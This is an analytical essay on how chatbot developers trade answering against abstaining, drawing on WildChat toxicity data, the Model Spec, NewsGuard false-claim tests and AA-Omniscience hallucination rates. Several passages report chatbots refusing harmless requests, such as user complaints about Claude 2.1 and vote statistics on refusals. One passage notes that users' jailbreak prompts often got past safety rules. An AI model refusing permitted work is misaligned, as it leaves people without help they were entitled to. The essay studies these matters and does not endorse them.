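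The detectors available in 2023 were poor at finding toxicity in conversations with chatbots, although toxicity is often said to be easier to detect. *ToxicChat* (2023) tested several on human-labelled examples from real conversations and found that tools designed for social media worked badly on them. Most of the messages flagged by the two detectors used on WildChat were flagged by only one of them. The advantage for developers was that they could keep using their labelled examples of toxicity, because an insulting message is toxic whichever model writes it. Labels for abstention go out of date whenever a model becomes able to answer more questions.

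Toxicity could fall quickly once a developer decided to act. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies in WildChat were toxic more often than the users' messages were. The share of toxic replies then dropped sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an OpenAI update released on June 27. Determined users could still get around the rules. Six of the seven most common prompts written for that purpose in WildChat succeeded between 38% and 71% of the time.

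No test measures toxicity and hallucination on one scale, so it is also hard to show that toxicity fell faster overall. In ShareChat, the detector flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies, a slightly higher share than for users' messages. Some of those replies may have been permissible, such as fiction with sexual content, but the figure doesn't suggest that toxicity had disappeared by late 2025.

Bad publicity might have made toxicity more urgent, although hallucination caused embarrassments on the same scale. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after users had taught it to post racist messages. Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022 because it produced convincing nonsense, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after a factual error. A difference in publicity is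 more plausible for everyday mistakes, because people can recognize a racist reply from a screenshot but have to check a birthday to find out that it is wrong.

### Which version of the contrast survives

People disliked safety refusals at least as much as they disliked a chatbot's admission that it couldn't help. But refusing only clearly toxic requests does little harm overall to a general-purpose chatbot's business, because such requests are rare and come largely from people whom most companies are content to lose. Abstaining on a substantial share of factual questions would affect far more customers. The early chatbots also refused many harmless requests, which reduced this advantage.

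A refusal also protects the company more when the request is dangerous. If a model gives someone instructions for a nerve agent, they are harmful because they are correct, and the developer can expect the blame. The developer loses nothing when the model gives a wrong date that nobody checks. Anthropic took such dangers seriously enough to accept, when it released its recent models, that they would refuse some legitimate requests from scientists and programmers.

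None of these studies measured factual errors, so the comparison with toxicity can't show what share of hallucinations came from the dislike of abstention. It does limit how much that dislike can explain, because developers trained their models to make refusals that users voted heavily against, collected special data for this, and then spent years making those refusals more precise. They could have accepted unpopular abstentions too, if they had considered factual errors as damaging as toxic replies and had been able to target the abstentions accurately enough.

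## How developers have set the balance between answering and accuracy

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has ranked replies to a factual question since its first version in May 2024. A confident right answer comes first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, the model should mention its doubts whenever they would, or should, change what the user does.

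Under this order, a model should answer when its confidence is above some threshold between 0 and 100% and decline when it is below, which rules out both guessing at everything and answering nothing. The threshold could be almost anywhere in that range. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. The model should then decline below 38% confidence, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer confidently above 88%. If a confident wrong answer loses only 0.6 points, the order stays the same, but the model should never hedge and should answer confidently whenever it is more than 37.5% sure. A developer could therefore follow the order exactly and still sell a model whose confident answers were often wrong.

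The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more explicit that failing to help usually has a downside, and it says Claude should never treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. It also says Claude should admit when it doesn't know, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Most of its warnings about too much caution concern safety refusals and needless disclaimers, so they give little guidance on questions such as an obscure person's birthday. Like the Model Spec, it recognizes the harm of both unhelpful and inaccurate answers, but gives neither a weight that a developer could use in training.

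Publishing a ranking doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. OpenAI released o4-mini eleven months after the first Model Spec. The company's policy ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but the model guessed at nearly every SimpleQA question. Either OpenAI couldn't yet train a small reasoning model to follow the policy, or it gave other goals priority.

### Rewarding doubt in 2023

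OpenAI's researchers had worked out much of this policy a year before they published it. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder who led the company's work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. He argued that training a model to imitate human answers can cause hallucination. The model learns to guess when an example answer contains a fact it doesn't know, and it learns to withhold information when the example says "I don't know" about something it does know. The person writing the examples can't tell which of these is happening.

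Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning with a grader that would give the most credit for a correct answer without a hedge, less for a correct answer with one, and the heaviest penalty for a confident error. OpenAI therefore had a scheme for rewarding honest doubt within five months of launching ChatGPT, although the talk doesn't show which rewards the company used in its products.

That November, Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to admit uncertainty. Anthropic reported that the new model made half as many false statements on a set of hard factual questions, and presented this as a gain in honesty. Graders distinguished wrong claims, such as naming the wrong city as Bolivia's fifth most populous, from admissions of uncertainty. However, Anthropic did not report how many correct answers the new model withheld, so the improvement may have come partly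 from moving along the risk–coverage curve.

Claude 2.1 ranked below both Claude 2.0 and the original Claude on Chatbot Arena, as expected if the claim were true. But users were also complaining that it refused harmless requests, and in Pasch's analysis of votes from the same website, ethical refusals lost more support than admissions of inability. The lower rank therefore can't be attributed to abstention. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus gave twice as many right answers as Claude 2.1 on hard open-ended questions and fewer wrong ones, so the newer model answered more questions without making more errors.

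### News chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, found a large shift in the other direction. It regularly tests ten leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. It asks each chatbot a neutral question about each claim, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a question a propagandist might ask, which makes 300 prompts in all. The table compares the results for August 2024 and August 2025 from NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025). The last row is calculated from the other three.

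| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Debunked, as a share of responses | 74% | 65% |

In 2025 the chatbots both debunked and repeated more false claims. If they had answered the 31% of prompts they used to decline, and done so as accurately as they answered the rest, the share of false replies would have risen from 18% to about 26%. Answering every prompt could explain about half of the rise. The other nine points need a different explanation, because the replies also became less reliable on average.

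NewsGuard's own explanation is web search. In 2024 many chatbots declined questions about recent events because their training data ended too early. A year later they could search the web, and some of what they found came from websites set up to spread propaganda. One such site invented a remark by the speaker of Moldova's parliament comparing Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. These chatbots were repeating a false source rather than guessing, so penalizing guesses or improving a model's estimate of its own knowledge wouldn't necessarily prevent such errors.

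Search also gave developers less reason to have chatbots decline questions about recent news. A chatbot without search can't say anything useful about last week's news, so it loses few correct answers by declining. Once it can search, declining every such question would mean losing all its correct debunkings. The fall in non-responses from 31% to zero may therefore reflect this new ability more than a new attitude to risk. Some of the non-responses in 2024 were probably also safety refusals, since a third of the prompts imitated people trying to spread falsehoods, and some chatbots avoided political subjects.

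None of the ten chatbots declined to answer a prompt in August 2025, but their error rates differed widely. Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT 40%, Perplexity 47% and Inflection's chatbot 57%. With only 30 prompts for each chatbot, small differences mean little, but the gap between Claude's three false replies and Inflection's seventeen is too large to ignore. Those companies could have reduced falsehoods by choosing better sources, without leaving any questions unanswered.

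### A year of AA-Omniscience results

AA-Omniscience compares models without search. The table shows results per 100 questions on the original version of the test. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the headline score. The "neither" column combines abstentions with answers too imprecise to count.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Neither | Omniscience hallucination rate |
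|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | 59 | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | by September 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
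| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% |

Google's models changed most. Gemini 3 Pro set the accuracy record when it came out, but it had the same hallucination rate as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google had increased the model's knowledge without reducing its tendency to guess. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

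That drop came with very little loss of accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly at launch and 56% on the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis showed in March 2026, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55%. On either figure, the newer model made over 40% fewer errors, and its accuracy was within about two points of the older model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have known more than Gemini 3 Pro and withheld some of the additional right answers, which would make the true loss larger, but a customer who switched to it would have seen almost no drop in accuracy.

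OpenAI made a similar change six months later and gained accuracy as well. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher, so it gave about half as many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis remarked that some other models had lost accuracy in reducing hallucination, but this one had not. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have had more knowledge or been better at selecting which questions to decline.

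In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus left about a third of the questions without a precise answer, far more than Gemini 3 Pro did. Anthropic's later models answered more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

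Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, and its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, the highest figure recorded until then. Wrong answers also rose by 1.8 points, so the headline score didn't change. If Fable 5.1 knew no more than Fable 5, only half of its extra answers were right. A developer who wanted the accuracy record would accept that tradeoff, while one who judged by the headline score would be indifferent between the two models.

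When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, it found that Anthropic passed flagged questions to an older Claude model. Most of these were scientific questions, and some were from AA-Omniscience, so a small part of Fable 5's score reflects the older model's answers.

xAI also shows how far a company can move. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026 a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of any model on the test that Jackson and colleagues designed, at 17%. Google's shift was thus not unique, and it did not depend on some method that only Google had.

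### The new questions and the November models

Results from before and after October 2026 are not comparable, because version 1.1 of the test has different questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the easiest questions and corrected some others that were ambiguous or wrong. Headline scores fell by two points on average, but individual models could change much more. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% without any change to the model, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51% to 50%.

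The corrections may explain why Argon benefited most. A model can give a right answer and be marked wrong if the test's reference answer is faulty. A few such questions hardly affect the error rate of a model that makes 19 real errors per 100 questions, but they could account for most of the errors of a model that rarely guesses. Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% with Argon's 4% would therefore attribute to the model some of the effect of changing the questions.

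The next table gives results on version 1.1. The figures for wrong answers are again calculated from published figures, as are Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
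| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68 or more | 19 or fewer | 13 or fewer | 59% |

The figures for both Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and its leaderboard from around the start of November gives the same hallucination rates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks later. Artificial Analysis ranked it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was probably at least the 68% of Fable 5.1, the previous leader. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55%.

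GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a rate of 50% on the new questions, so OpenAI's flagship had since become somewhat more likely to guess. The newer model may still have given fewer false answers, if it got enough additional questions right.

Google reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, had the company's lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests with Antigravity, its tool for coding agents, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A coding tool gives the model files to consult, so that result can't be compared with a test of what a model remembers. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) attributes Neon's one-point lead over Carbon on its main index to office work, visual reasoning and coding rather than better factual answers.

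Claude Fable 5.2 leads both in accuracy on AA-Omniscience and in the main index, where Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it a score of 65. Its accuracy rank alone doesn't show how it handles questions it can't answer. GPT-5.5 ranked first in accuracy in April with a hallucination rate of 86%, and Fable 5.1 later ranked first with a rate of 69%.

### What a customer would be choosing

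In these results, Claude Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. A little over a third of those 20 additional answers are right, so Opus 5.5 is the better choice only for someone whose break-even confidence is below about 36%. Comparing Carbon with Fable 5.1 gives nearly the same figure. Carbon is the better choice for anyone whose break-even confidence is 50%.

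The threshold for choosing between the two Gemini models is much higher. Carbon gives ten more right answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones, so about 80% of its additional answers are right. Argon is the better choice only for a customer who wants the model to be more than 80% sure before it answers. A lawyer checking a filing deadline might want that, but someone settling an argument about a film is unlikely to.

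On the same questions, Argon gave no precise answer half the time, and Fable 5.1 only a tenth of the time. The models differ this much even though the companies sell to overlapping groups of customers, compete on the same leaderboards and train with broadly similar methods. Benchmarks and customers may push every company towards answering, but the gap suggests that a company's own priorities or abilities also make a large difference.

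Model size doesn't explain the spread either. In 2025, Artificial Analysis found that larger models were more accurate but no less likely to guess, according to The Decoder. Some small Nvidia models had better headline scores than much larger competitors, and the older Llama-3.1-405B also did well. Larger models should have had lower hallucination rates if hallucination persisted simply because models weren't yet capable enough to identify questions they couldn't answer correctly.

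### Whether Argon lost right answers

On the original questions, Argon gave five fewer right answers per 100 than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 13 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Yet in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the main index of overall capability and matched GPT-6 Astra. Since Argon is more capable than its predecessor but answered fewer factual questions correctly, it seems to be holding answers back.

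But a company can improve a model's coding and reasoning while making it smaller or giving it less room for obscure facts, so Argon might lack some facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned. The comparison with Carbon has the same weakness. If the two models had learned the same facts and differed only in how readily they declined to answer, Argon would have been right on four in five of the questions that it declined and Carbon answered, which would be a high rate of over-abstention. But if Carbon had learned more facts, Argon may have been right to decline.

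Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess and counted how many right answers it had been withholding. Giving Argon the same instruction would separate the questions it can't answer from those it could answer but declines. Until someone runs that test, five points is a reasonable estimate of what a customer lost by moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon, but it doesn't measure how many right answers Argon lost by abstaining.

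Argon made about 15 fewer errors per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original test. It gave one fewer right answer for every three errors it avoided, which is a good exchange for anyone whose break-even confidence is above 25%. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Argon gave 13 fewer right answers and made 11 fewer errors. These two models had almost the same headline score, 42 and 43, although Argon declined far more often.

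### Votes and replacements

*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 ranked only seventh on April 27, 2026 in Text Arena, where people compare two replies without knowing which models wrote them. If users strongly punished abstention, the models most eager to answer, such as GPT-5.5, should have done best in these votes. Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had a higher headline score than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience despite lower accuracy, so it must have made fewer errors.

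This is evidence against a large penalty for abstention in everyday votes, but not against a small one. People ask Text Arena for poems, code and advice as well as facts, and a model has no reason to answer "I don't know" to most of those requests. Style may also have hidden an effect in either direction.

Argon would be a better test because it abstained much more often, but votes on its replies would be just as hard to interpret. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, Argon met more of the stated requirements than any earlier model but did poorly on presentation, where Carbon later scored 293 points higher. Voters who disliked Argon's replies might have been reacting to their layout. A fair comparison would need two versions of the same model that differed only in how often they abstained.

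Google replaced Argon with Neon in its Gemini app in November, seven weeks after Argon first appeared (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). Neon is cheaper to run and scores 11 points higher on the main index, which is reason enough to replace Argon, so the change doesn't show that customers rejected the most cautious of the leading models. Google has not linked the decision to abstention, and it continues to promote low hallucination as a strength of Neon.

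### Deliberate tuning and side effects

A model's answer rate may change without anyone having chosen it. OpenAI's system card for o3, a report published with the model in April 2025, includes results from PersonQA, a test of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for the older o1 and 33% for o3, while accuracy rose from 47% to 59%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. It also wrote that it needed more research to understand the result, which suggests it hadn't chosen the change deliberately.

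Kirichenko and colleagues found the same kind of side effect in the open model Tülu 3, which abstained less after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Companies greatly expanded this training in 2025 and 2026, mainly to improve coding and mathematics. Some of the high rates in the tables may therefore come from training that rewarded models for solving problems and also made them abstain less on factual questions.

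Google's results look more deliberate. Its rate fell from 88% to 50% and then, on the same questions, to 15%, and Google has described the reduction of fabrications as continuing progress. Training for coding and reasoning weakened abstention in other models, so it is unlikely to have produced such large falls by accident. Google most likely began to reward abstention, although only its training records could confirm that.

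Anthropic's announcement of Claude 2.1 is the clearest case of a company presenting abstention as a goal. The company's later move towards answering is harder to interpret. The constitution's warnings against too much caution are consistent with a deliberate change, but the move could also have resulted from training on more coding and office tasks, where giving up on a difficult problem usually earns no reward.

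The timing also fits a response to benchmarks, at least for Google. Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and added it to its main index in January 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Three months is long enough to adjust post-training, and the benchmark gave companies that wanted a higher rank a new reason to do so. But OpenAI had the same incentive when it released GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol later, and both had very high hallucination rates.

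The reward also did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra from guessing more than GPT-6 Astra. Under the weights in use that November, the rise from 50% to 59% lowered its index score by less than half a point, which gains elsewhere could easily offset. Fable 5.1 would earn about two points fewer than Carbon from AA-Omniscience. These losses matter, but a company that expects larger gains from better coding might reasonably focus on coding instead.

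All these rates also depend on the test's instruction to answer only if confident. Argon's 4% therefore shows that Google could make a leading model very selective when instructed to be, but it doesn't show how often Argon would guess in the Gemini app.

### How many errors the balance could explain

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the most useful estimate. Wrong answers fell from about 41 to 22 per 100 questions at nearly the same accuracy, so the older model could have avoided up to 46% of its errors on this test without noticeably lowering its accuracy. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra gives about 50% for Sol. Both figures are upper limits on the share of errors the older models could have avoided through caution alone, since some of the improvement may have come from new knowledge or a better confidence signal.

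These figures also don't show how much the fear of abstaining explains. If abstaining lowered accuracy, the measure developers favoured, as little as it appears to have, they had little to fear, and neglect or a lack of good methods is a more plausible explanation for the earlier guessing. The loss of accuracy from abstaining better explains the guessing that remained in November 2026. To cut GPT-6.2 Astra's roughly 19 errors to Carbon's five, OpenAI might have had to give up around ten right answers in every 100, unless it could first match Google's ability to choose which questions to decline.
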